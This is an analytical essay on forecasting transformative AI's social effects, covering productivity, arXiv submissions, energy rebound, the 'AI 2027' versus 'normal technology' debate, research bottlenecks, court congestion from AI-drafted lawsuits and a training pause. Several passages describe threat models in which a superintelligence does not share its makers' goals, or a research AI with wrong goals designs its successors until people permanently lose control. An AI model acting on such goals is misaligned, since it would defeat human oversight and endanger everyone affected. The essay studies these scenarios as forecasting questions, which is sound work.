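Acemoglu's inputs are a more serious source of error. The exposure scores are based on models from early 2023, and Yin's team found that the scores depend heavily on which model does the rating. Tripling the share of exposed tasks would triple the estimate to about 2 per cent. He also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more than doing existing tasks more cheaply.

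The productivity data can't yet settle the question. American output per hour grew faster in 2025 than its average for the 2010s, but growth had already picked up before most firms used AI. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points a year, an effect too small to detect in the figures for 2025 and 2026 because growth ordinarily varies far more than that from one year to the next. Several years of much faster growth would count against the estimate, provided that economists could rule out other causes. Slow growth would be harder to interpret, because productivity gains can come long after a technology starts to spread. Electric motors had been spreading for two decades before factory productivity surged.

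### Cheaper papers

AI's effect on scientific publishing has been easier to see. The first-order forecast is that AI helps researchers write papers faster, so they have more time for research. But they can also use that time to write more papers. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them, roughly doubled in two years and reached 40,363 in September 2026.

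Volunteer moderators check papers before they appear on arXiv. AI had made papers much easier to write without making them equally easy to check. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in response to AI.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). That is 4 per cent more than in September, which is faster than the average of about 3 per cent a month needed to double submissions in two years. Submissions might have risen further without the cap. But the cap affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers in a month. It doesn't limit the number of submitters,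 and co-authors may be able to take turns submitting.

A forecaster in 2024 could have predicted the direction of these reactions without knowing much about AI. Posting a paper on arXiv is free and researchers' careers often depend on how much they publish, so they had little reason not to write more once it became easier. Predicting the cap would have been harder, because arXiv could also have charged a fee, recruited more moderators or used AI to screen papers. The submission figures don't measure whether science has gained. To find out, researchers would need to compare how often others use or reproduce findings from papers written before and after AI became common, and how much time readers spend finding the good ones.

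### Does AI save energy or use more?

Data centres used about 1 per cent of the world's electricity in 2018, and they use more now. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites the International Energy Agency's figure of about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent. The agency projects that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030, mostly because of AI. AI's present share of that use is uncertain, because the same buildings run other software, companies publish little about each use, and studies define AI differently.

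These figures cover the electricity AI uses directly. AI could also save energy elsewhere, for example by controlling a building's heating or planning lorry routes, and people could react by using more of the cheaper service, an effect called rebound. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 environmental studies of AI and found that only 11 per cent examined systemic effects such as rebound. Of the studies that looked at a particular application, 92 per cent were positive about AI's impact, compared with 53 per cent of those that looked at systemic effects. Some of this gap arises because engineers who study an application have often designed it to save energy, but we would also expect a gap if many of them had left out people's reactions.

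He and colleagues estimated the total effect of AI on energy use in American buildings, industry and freight. In their model, if AI cuts the energy needed per unit of activity by a share η and activity grows by a share ε, energy use is multiplied by (1 − η)(1 + ε). With a 20 per cent efficiency gain, activity has to grow by 25 per cent to cancel the saving. In their central estimate, full adoption of AI saves about 64 terawatt-hours a year in commercial buildings but adds 366 in industry and 328 in transport. The net increase is about 630 terawatt-hours, or 3.6 times what American data centres used in 2023, though most of it would be in fuels other than electricity.

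This is a scenario rather than a measurement. He and colleagues acknowledge that no AI-specific estimates of rebound exist for these sectors, so they took values from research on other technologies. They multiplied the reaction by 0.3 to 0.7 in commercial buildings and by 1.5 to 2.5 in industry and transport. Energy use rises when this multiplier is above roughly 0.8, so the ranges they chose largely determine which sectors save energy. In transport, the central estimate implies that activity grows by about two-thirds.

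The net increase would be a case of backfire, but evidence on earlier technologies does not show that backfire is the general rule. He and colleagues themselves cite a long-run rebound of about 32 per cent for road transport. With a rebound of that size, AI would still save about two-thirds of the energy expected. They recommend adding questions about AI to official surveys of energy use in buildings, factories and freight. Researchers could then compare similar factories that adopted AI at different times, recording each factory's energy use and output.

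## Do lessons from earlier technologies carry over to transformative AI?

He and colleagues took their rebound values from older technologies because nobody has measured them for AI. Most forecasts of AI's effects rely on history somewhere, and the main objection is that transformative AI may not follow the same patterns.

People were able to adjust to earlier technologies because they could move to work the machines couldn't do and had time to adapt. Bank tellers, for example, began selling loans, and American factories took three decades to raise the electric share of their drive power from almost nothing to nearly four-fifths. If AI can do most human work, it can also do most of the new work that appears when goods become cheaper. If it reaches that point within a few years, firms, schools and legislatures will still be reacting to an earlier version. Demand for horses shows what can happen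 when machines take over the remaining work too. It grew in the railway age, because goods still had to get to and from the station, and collapsed once lorries could make those journeys.

### Normal technology or runaway research?

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will change the economy about as gradually as electricity did. In a World Bank talk with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Diffusion begins when early users try the product and continues as people and organisations change how they work. A better model speeds up only the first stage. Companies still have to build reliable products, redesign jobs and satisfy regulators, and they move most slowly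 where a mistake could injure someone.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published the same month, starts with AI research, where the makers of the technology are also its first users. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over most of its research in 2027 and make progress ten times as fast. The agents then create a superhuman AI researcher, and by the end of the year there is a superintelligence that doesn't share its makers' goals.

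Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the main limits on AI's power are outside the software, so an AI that improves its own design doesn't remove them. A medical AI, for example, would still have to wait for the results of clinical trials.

Both groups later set out their points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, including learning and adapting, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view would have failed in that case. But they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, while the *AI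 2027* group thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten.

Much of the evidence from the last few years doesn't help us decide which side is right, because both sides expected gradual effects at this stage. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that a slow start doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies. That is correct, though a slow start does give institutions some of the time they had to adapt to earlier technologies.

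The *AI 2027* group first moved its forecasts later, then earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028 when the scenario appeared and 2030 by late 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

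These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose. Lifland and colleagues want companies and governments to slow it, so their forecasts leave out a reaction they hope to provoke.

Their main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It also judged that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's reasoning. Under even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model, the chance of AI having so large an effect by November was less than 4 per cent. Either AI is speeding up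 research much sooner than they expected or METR's estimate is too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position but made it more specific. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that there will be no sudden break even if AI performs every task in most office jobs. He argues that people can hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify, and will do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. If he is right, people will remain a bottleneck.

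### Why the last task matters most

Suppose a consultant needs ten hours to produce a report, five for drafting it and five for checking it. If AI makes drafting ten times faster, a report takes 5.5 hours and the consultant can produce 82 per cent more of them. Even if drafting becomes a thousand times faster, a report still takes just over five hours, nearly all of it spent on checking, so output only roughly doubles.

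This assumes that every report needs a fixed amount of checking. If clients would accept longer reports with less checking, drafting could partly replace it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily it can. The table gives output as a multiple of its old level, assuming that consultants can move freely between the two tasks:

| What AI speeds up | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
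|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Drafting, 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 | 32 | 500 |
| Both tasks, 10 times | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both tasks, 1,000 times | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the tasks are poor substitutes, with an elasticity below 1, the slower one limits total output. However fast drafting becomes, output can at most double at an elasticity of 0, or quadruple at 0.5. A modest improvement in both tasks then raises output more than an enormous improvement in one.

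While checking reports still needs a person, consultants can move into that work, and their time may become more valuable because no report can be finished without it. Once AI can check reports too, consultants lose that advantage. If $2 of computing does the checking a person does in an hour, a firm has no reason to pay a person more than $2 an hour for it, unless its clients want a human. Chips, electricity and the number of clients then limit output, and wages can fall while output rises.

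The change could also come without much warning. At an elasticity of 0, output rises by only 10 per cent as drafting goes from ten to a thousand times faster. A forecaster who extrapolated from that period would miss how output changes once AI can also check drafts.

Software development currently looks like the first two rows of the table. According to Narayanan's note, AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe much office work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses only the middle. They think better models alone won't be enough to compress the other two. The record so far supports their description and is good evidence against the idea that firms dismiss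 most of their engineers once AI can write code. It can't support their prediction about better models, because strong AGI would by definition be able to decide and deliver as well. American payroll data also suggest that total demand for engineers can hold up while beginners lose out.

### The bottleneck in AI research

The same arithmetic applies to AI research, where the scarce inputs are researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If each had supplied half of past progress, and the contribution from computing power stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range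 of two to three times.

She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, with an elasticity of 1. On that assumption, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She settles on about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12, though Lifland and colleagues warn that such reports may be too optimistic.

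The result depends on the elasticity. Consultants can switch from drafting to checking, but researchers can't turn spare hours into computing power, so their bottleneck is tighter. With the same equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could no more than double the rate at which algorithms improve, so a threefold speed-up would rule out that elasticity. At the low end of METR's range, where total progress is 1.3 times as fast, algorithms would improve 1.6 times as fast, which an elasticity of 0.5 allows.

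Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also reaches a mixed conclusion. He thinks a doubling without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse, but not a shortage that appears later. Because of the report, he now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to produce enough extra research to bring about the next improvement at least as quickly, even as new ideas become harder to find.

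### How fast is AI changing, and how fast are people adopting it?

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks, or growing tenfold in a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, in 22 months models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours.

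The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take never changed the doubling time by more than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The meaning of each doubling is less clear. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

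Most of these tasks have answers that a computer can check, which also makes them easier to train on. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures on which progress had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But the best recent models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

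Ordinary work is messier than a test, so benchmark scores can overstate how long a task AI can complete at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time with what OpenAI and Google found on their own employees' work. The benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Five doublings multiply task length by 32, so if those gaps stayed the same, real work would be only about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. But Naam finds that OpenAI's gap widened between June and October 2026. If it keeps widening, the benchmark trend is a poor guide to when firms can hand over long projects.

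Adoption is harder to measure, because a firm can count as a user of AI when one employee asks a chatbot a question, so the share of working time that involves AI is more informative. In figures from Narayanan's talk, which predate today's agents, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours involved it. Software firms have since moved much faster. Narayanan recalls that in 2025 people still only hoped or feared that AI would write nearly all of a company's code, and that a year later many companies had roughly reached that point. A software firm can install a coding agent in an afternoon, without the new building that a manufacturer needed when switching to electric motors.

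So far, the slow part has been changing everything around the tool. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan could still point to ordinary economic growth and American unemployment below 5 per cent. The delay before firms adopt AI has therefore shrunk much more than the delay before it changes the economy. This fits their account, but the same pattern would appear if a bottleneck were limiting AI's effects and AI were about to remove it.

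### Three limits of equilibrium reasoning

Equilibrium reasoning assumes that a technology stays much the same while people adjust to it. This was roughly true of roads and electric motors. But if a law firm takes two years to reorganise itself around today's AI, and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about a hundred times longer by the time it finishes, and the firm may need a different plan. People would then never reach an equilibrium, where nobody has reason to change further. The method still works for quick reactions, such as researchers posting more papers when writing becomes easier.

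There may also be more than one stable outcome. If clinics won't use diagnostic software without malpractice cover, insurers can't learn what its errors cost, so they have a reason to keep refusing cover. If many clinics already used it, insurers could set a price and the clinics would keep using it. A forecaster who knew the software's accuracy and everyone's preferences still couldn't say which outcome a country would reach. A small intervention can decide the outcome, such as the offer by IDx-DR's maker to pay for the program's mistakes.

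Even a correct forecast of the end point can miss most of the harm. For example, lorry drivers' jobs could disappear through retirement or dismissals, but only dismissals would put hundreds of thousands of people out of work at once. Events along the way may also prevent the expected end point. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it, so attacks can come before defences. Lifland and colleagues fear that companies will let a research AI with the wrong goals design its successors. If people permanently lost control of AI this way, it would hardly matter how well the labour market would have adjusted by 2040.

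### What can a forecaster borrow?

History is most useful for forecasting reactions that depend on human wants, physical construction or human decisions, and least useful for those that depend on people doing work that AI can't do.

| What the forecast needs | Is history a good guide? | What would show that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| How much more people travel or heat their homes as costs fall | Yes, for cost changes of a familiar size | Use rises by much more or less than it did after similar changes |
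| How long it takes to replace buildings, vehicles and power lines | Yes, while people do most of the construction | Building times fall sharply |
| How long legislatures and courts take to act | Roughly, though they can hurry in a crisis | They routinely settle AI questions in weeks |
| How long firms take to adopt a tool | Not for software firms, where the delay is already much shorter, but perhaps for others | Other industries also adopt AI much faster than they adopted earlier software |
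| How many jobs return as output grows | Only while people still do an essential part of the work | Output grows, but displaced workers don't find comparable jobs |

Economists estimated the elasticities in the first row from modest changes in price. AI might cut the cost of some services by 90 per cent or more, and the estimates may not hold for changes that large. Economists have not observed, for example, how much legal advice people would buy at a hundredth of its present price.

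The last row matters most for forecasts about jobs, but total employment is a slow way to test it. Researchers could instead follow people who leave the most automated occupations and compare their pay and hours two years later with those of similar people who left the same occupations before 2022. If the later group does about as well, people are still finding work that AI can't do. If each new group does worse while output in those occupations keeps rising and the wider economy is healthy, the old pattern is probably breaking down.

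One useful test in the dispute over AI research is whether progress keeps accelerating when the supply of computing power grows more slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect outside limits to slow progress, and Davidson's later bottleneck would slow it too. Continued acceleration would be strong evidence for the mechanism in *AI 2027*, particularly if AI also became better at choosing research directions and its performance on real projects started to catch up with its benchmark results. The two groups have said they are working together on measures that could distinguish their predicted futures in advance. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that companies already hold much of the data these measures would need, but that outsiders may not be allowed to see it.

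## How should a forecast of transformative AI's social effects be built?

Forecasts that ignore reactions tend to go wrong at the same few points, so a forecaster can check those points in a fixed order:

1. Name a quantity that somebody will measure, and a date.
2. Forecast it as if the technology didn't exist.
3. Estimate the direct effect, with everyone otherwise behaving as before.
4. List the people and organisations that gain or lose enough to react.
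5. Estimate how large each reaction will be and how long it will take.
6. Find the *binding constraint*, the input that can't grow and so limits the rest.
7. Make a separate forecast for each major policy choice.
8. Report a range of outcomes with probabilities.

A consequence list contains only the third step. Skipping the first step is especially harmful with AI, because people use the same words for different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, separate what AI can do from how widely people use it and how much society changes as a result. In a survey they cite, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

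### Court claims when drafting is nearly free

AI can already write a *complaint*, the document that opens a lawsuit, at almost no cost. A list of first-order consequences would record this as "less work for lawyers". Suppose that drafting takes up 30 per cent of lawyers' hours and AI removes nine-tenths of it. Lawyers would then work 27 per cent fewer hours, but this estimate also assumes that the cases would stay the same.

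A fuller forecast could estimate how much longer a civil case filed in a US federal district court in September 2030 will take than one filed in 2025. Courts record when cases open and close, so anyone could check the answer. The forecast would still need to define its measures carefully, including when a year starts. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 lawsuits by people without lawyers "so far in 2026 (as of May)". If that count starts in October, when the courts' year begins, the annual rate is about 44,000; if it starts in January, the rate is about 70,000. The figures below use court years and leave out prisoners' cases.

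The second step is to forecast what would happen without AI. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people without lawyers were involved in an average of 23,210 cases a year from 2005 to 2022, a steady 11 per cent or so of the total. Cases in which everyone has a lawyer are harder to project. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, counted about 205,000 of these in 2025 across 89 districts, which is 21 per cent more than in 2022 but 3 per cent fewer than in 2019. A forecaster could therefore conclude that AI had brought lawyers many more cases if the comparison started in 2022, or that it had taken a few away if it started in 2019. This example assumes that, without AI, there would be 23,000 cases a year involving people without lawyers and 205,000 in which everyone has one.

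### Who reacts?

In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the claim. Suppose a lawyer costs $20,000 and wins 60 per cent of the time, while a person acting alone spends $5,000 worth of effort on drafting and wins 20 per cent of the time. Everyone who sues also pays the federal filing fee of $405. Going alone makes sense only for a claim of at least $27,025, because a 20 per cent chance of winning that sum just covers the cost of $5,405. If AI cuts the drafting effort by 90 per cent, that threshold falls to $4,525, and the smallest claim worth hiring a lawyer for rises from $37,500 to $48,750. AI therefore leads more people with small claims to sue and some people with larger claims to go to court without a lawyer.

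Self-represented cases rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, almost entirely because more plaintiffs represented themselves. This matters for the forecast about lawyers because a company or government agency that is sued will usually need a lawyer to respond. Lawyers are also filing more. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the motions, responses, orders and hearings that a court records in each case. In the first 180 days of a case with lawyers, the number rose from 18.2 before AI to 22.5 in mid-2025.

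Law firms can also react by changing their prices. Zhang and colleagues, who work for the AI company micro1, report that revenue at the 100 largest American firms grew by 13 per cent in 2025, while hours at the 50 of those firms with data rose by only 0.1 per cent. One explanation, from their model, is that as AI improves cheaper firms, the most price-sensitive clients move to them, and the expensive firms can charge the remaining clients more. But companies were already moving work to cheaper firms before generative AI, so these figures are weak evidence of an AI effect. They do show that lawyers' hours and income need separate forecasts.

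To estimate how much of the rise in self-represented cases is due to AI, Zhang and colleagues compared non-prisoner cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts. By 2025 the self-represented share of non-prisoner cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the self-represented share of prisoners' petitions, or by 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. The comparison removes the effects of local shocks that affect both groups equally. However, about 90 per cent of prisoners' petitions already came from people without lawyers, so that share had little room to rise.

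The complaints suggest a smaller role for AI than the rise in self-represented cases does. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that self-represented plaintiffs' share of cases rose from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent, so roughly a third of such cases since generative AI arrived are beyond what the earlier share would predict. But in the two categories where the increase was especially large, only 13.9 per cent of complaints that weren't on standard forms showed signs of AI drafting, after correcting for false positives. The test would miss people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves, as some may have done. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* rightly objects that AI doesn't explain all of the increase.

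The differences between types of case are better evidence that easier drafting matters. The self-represented share rose from 26 to 38 per cent in civil rights cases, where a plaintiff has to write out what happened, but by only half a percentage point in intellectual property cases. It didn't rise in California's small-claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form.

### The limit on judges' time

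The courts can't simply hire more judges to keep up, because only Congress can add federal judges, and it has added few since 1990. Current guidance also forbids judges to use AI to draft opinions. Yet Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases took no longer to resolve than before the pandemic. This may be partly because the courts had handled nearly as many cases before. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that the 2025 total was only about 4 per cent higher than in 2019.

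If filings keep growing, they will eventually exceed what judges can handle. A forecaster can estimate the delay by multiplying each year's cases by the work per case and carrying any work the courts can't finish into the next year. The unfinished work in September 2030, divided by the work the courts can do in a year, gives the extra wait in years.

The calculation starts from 2025's 41,000 self-represented and 205,000 other cases. All the values for 2030 are assumed, and filings and work per case change in equal yearly steps. In the central case, self-represented filings reach 80,000 a year by 2030, with smaller annual increases than in 2025. Work per case rises by 10 per cent, and the courts can finish 260,000 cases a year if each takes as much work as in 2025, about 5 per cent more than they received that year. These assumptions add six months to the wait. Without AI, the courts would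 receive 228,000 cases a year, with no extra wait. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Central value | Range tested | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases filed in 2030 | 80,000 | 45,000 to 120,000 | 1.3 to 11.9 months |
| Rise in work per case by 2030 | 10% | 0 to 25% | 2.5 to 11.7 months |
| Cases the courts can finish a year | 260,000 | 273,000 to 247,000 | 3.5 to 9.4 months |
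| Other cases filed in 2030 | 205,000 | 185,000 to 225,000 | 3.2 to 8.9 months |

The number of self-represented cases affects the result most, but work per case affects it almost as much and is much less certain. Docket entries per self-represented case rose by 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3, but nobody knows how much of a judge's time the extra entries take, since some motions can be dealt with in minutes. Timing a sample of judges at work would therefore improve this forecast more than another count of filings, which the courts already publish every year.

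The calculation leaves out at least one further reaction. If cases take longer, some people will settle or decide not to file, which would shorten the queue. This probably would not eliminate the queue, since much of it forms before claimants learn how long they will wait.

### Policy branches and a range

Congress and the courts will probably respond to long delays. A higher filing fee would now discourage far more claims than it used to, because the fee is a larger share of the cost of going to court alone. In the illustration above, the $405 fee makes up 7 per cent of that cost before AI and 45 per cent afterwards. Courts could also limit how often one person files, as arXiv did with submissions, or require more detail in each complaint. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI and sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a new lower court.

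| Policy from October 2027 | Assumed effect | Extra wait in 2030 | Self-represented cases filed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 6.0 months | 80,000 |
| Higher fees and stricter filing rules | 30% fewer self-represented cases | 2.8 months | 56,000 |
| AI assistance for judges | Courts finish 10% more cases | 2.2 months | 80,000 |

The second and third policies shorten the wait by similar amounts, but the second does so by keeping 24,000 cases a year out of court, which a forecast of delay alone would not show. In a related objection to Shah and Levy, Georgetown Law argues that describing these litigants as a burden blames people for using the only help they can afford. Counting cases filed is not enough either, because most self-represented cases still end in dismissal. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it was "sort of unclear"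 whether people were getting more access to justice.

Keeping the branches separate also makes the forecast more useful to the people who choose between them. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who hears that some event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different policies.

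The last step is to turn each branch into a range. Suppose the low, central and high values for self-represented filings have chances of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, and so do those for work per case. If the two are independent and the rules stay as they are, the median wait is six months. The wait has a 31 per cent chance of being under three months and the same chance of being about a year or more. The worst combination has a 6 per cent chance and gives a wait of 18 months. These long waits are less likely than the calculation suggests if Congress would step in before they developed.

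### How much does a six-week training delay matter?

Direct and modelled estimates diverged much more widely in a dispute about AI development itself. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The direct estimate is that any dangerous abilities in the next models will arrive six weeks late. A day later, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the median delay in the AI Futures Project's model was only two to three days. By that estimate, research would recover about 95 per cent of the lost time.

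The main reason is that Anthropic's research staff can keep testing methods on smaller models and improving the ones they have, and the run that starts in January can use what they learn. As a rough equivalent, if research ran 5 to 7 per cent slower for six weeks, the company would lose two to three days.

The same group's estimates for other policies help explain the result:

| Policy | Modelled delay |
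|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, and 4 weeks until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Cap of 15% on the share of computing power used to improve AI's capabilities | About a year until the intelligence explosion |

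The last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). A waiting period for every new model slows the feedback in which each model helps to build the next. Using the same takeoff model, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that even this effect is limited, because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Researchers have no easy way around a cap on computing power, because it reduces an input they need for experiments.

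The estimate of two to three days rests on several disputable assumptions, including how well other research can replace a large training run. If researchers can learn what they need only from the new model, the delay would be closer to six weeks. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly underestimates the delay.

The model also needs an assumption about how capable AI must be before it can take over AI research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to work this out from coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double and extend the trend. If uplift is 2, the next doubling takes it to 3 and the one after that to 5. They used to rely on METR's time horizons, but concluded that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding.

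The forecast dates are very sensitive to such choices. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test result will be useful in practice. This change moved the date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The delay estimate may be less sensitive, because the forecasts with and without the pause would both move. Both versions hold the growth of computing power fixed, so investment doesn't respond to faster or slower progress.

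A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, even two days is too high. On the other hand, Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may extend the pause if safety and security are not good enough by January.

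It is more believable that the pause delayed dangerous capabilities by a few days than by six weeks, because research clearly continued. But when Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", he was comparing it with the lead that American AI companies have over each other, which is rarely more than a few months. The delay was also meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and six weeks of that work may be valuable even if the capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The response of other companies could matter more than the pause itself, because they could use the time to catch up or, as Amodei hopes, adopt similar rules.

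### What each forecasting tool holds fixed

The court example needs only a few lines of arithmetic. Forecasts about whole societies usually need larger tools, which differ in which parts of society can react.

Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) links three sets of equations. In the first, spending on chips and research increases *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In the second, effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can perform. The third describes an economy that produces goods with people, machines and AI, and invests some of the proceeds in more AI. Automation can therefore fund further automation, and investors spend more now if they expect automation to succeed. GATE could help estimate how soon AI will be able to do most legal drafting, but it doesn't model whether courts would become congested or Congress would raise a fee.

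Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) starts from a single technology, software copies of human brains, and applies standard economics to a society in which they do nearly all the work. Anyone can copy a skilled worker, so competition drives wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy. Hanson can reason about a world with no historical precedent because the copies think and want things as people do. This assumption is also the main limit on applying his conclusions today, since current AI systems are not copies of anyone's brain.

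In a year-by-year scenario such as *AI 2027*, writers have to decide who does what next, so they are likely to think of reactions that a list would miss. But each decision becomes fixed once they write it down, and the rest of the story builds on it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a path on which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. The group presents it as a recommendation as well as a forecast, so readers shouldn't treat it as the most likely future.

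In an *agent-based simulation*, each simulated person or organisation follows a rule and interacts with the others. A claimant might sue whenever the expected payment exceeds the cost, and a judge might always take the oldest case. The simulation could show long queues in a few districts that would not be visible in an average. But the modeller chooses the rules, and quite different rules can fit the same past data.

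The Forecasting Research Institute's *conditional trees* rely on people's judgement instead of equations. Experts start with a long-term question and look for earlier events that would change their answer. Suppose they see a 50 per cent chance that court delays will exceed six months in 2030, and a 30 per cent chance that judges will be allowed to use AI by 2028. If judges are allowed to use it, the experts' forecast of long delays falls to 20 per cent, and if not, it rises to 63. Weighted by their probabilities, the two branches average about 50 per cent, the original forecast (0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 63). The event is worth including because either result changes the forecast a lot. The experts could leave out an event that moved it only to 48 or 51 per cent.

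| Tool | What can react | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Investment, output and the pace of automation | Laws and politics, and how much computing power each task needs |
| Year-by-year scenario | Anyone the writers think of | Each decision once it is in the story |
| *The Age of Em* | Wages, prices and ways of living | The kind of AI, and human nature |
| Agent-based simulation | What each agent does | The rules agents follow |
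| Conditional tree | The probability of the final outcome | The set of events in the tree |

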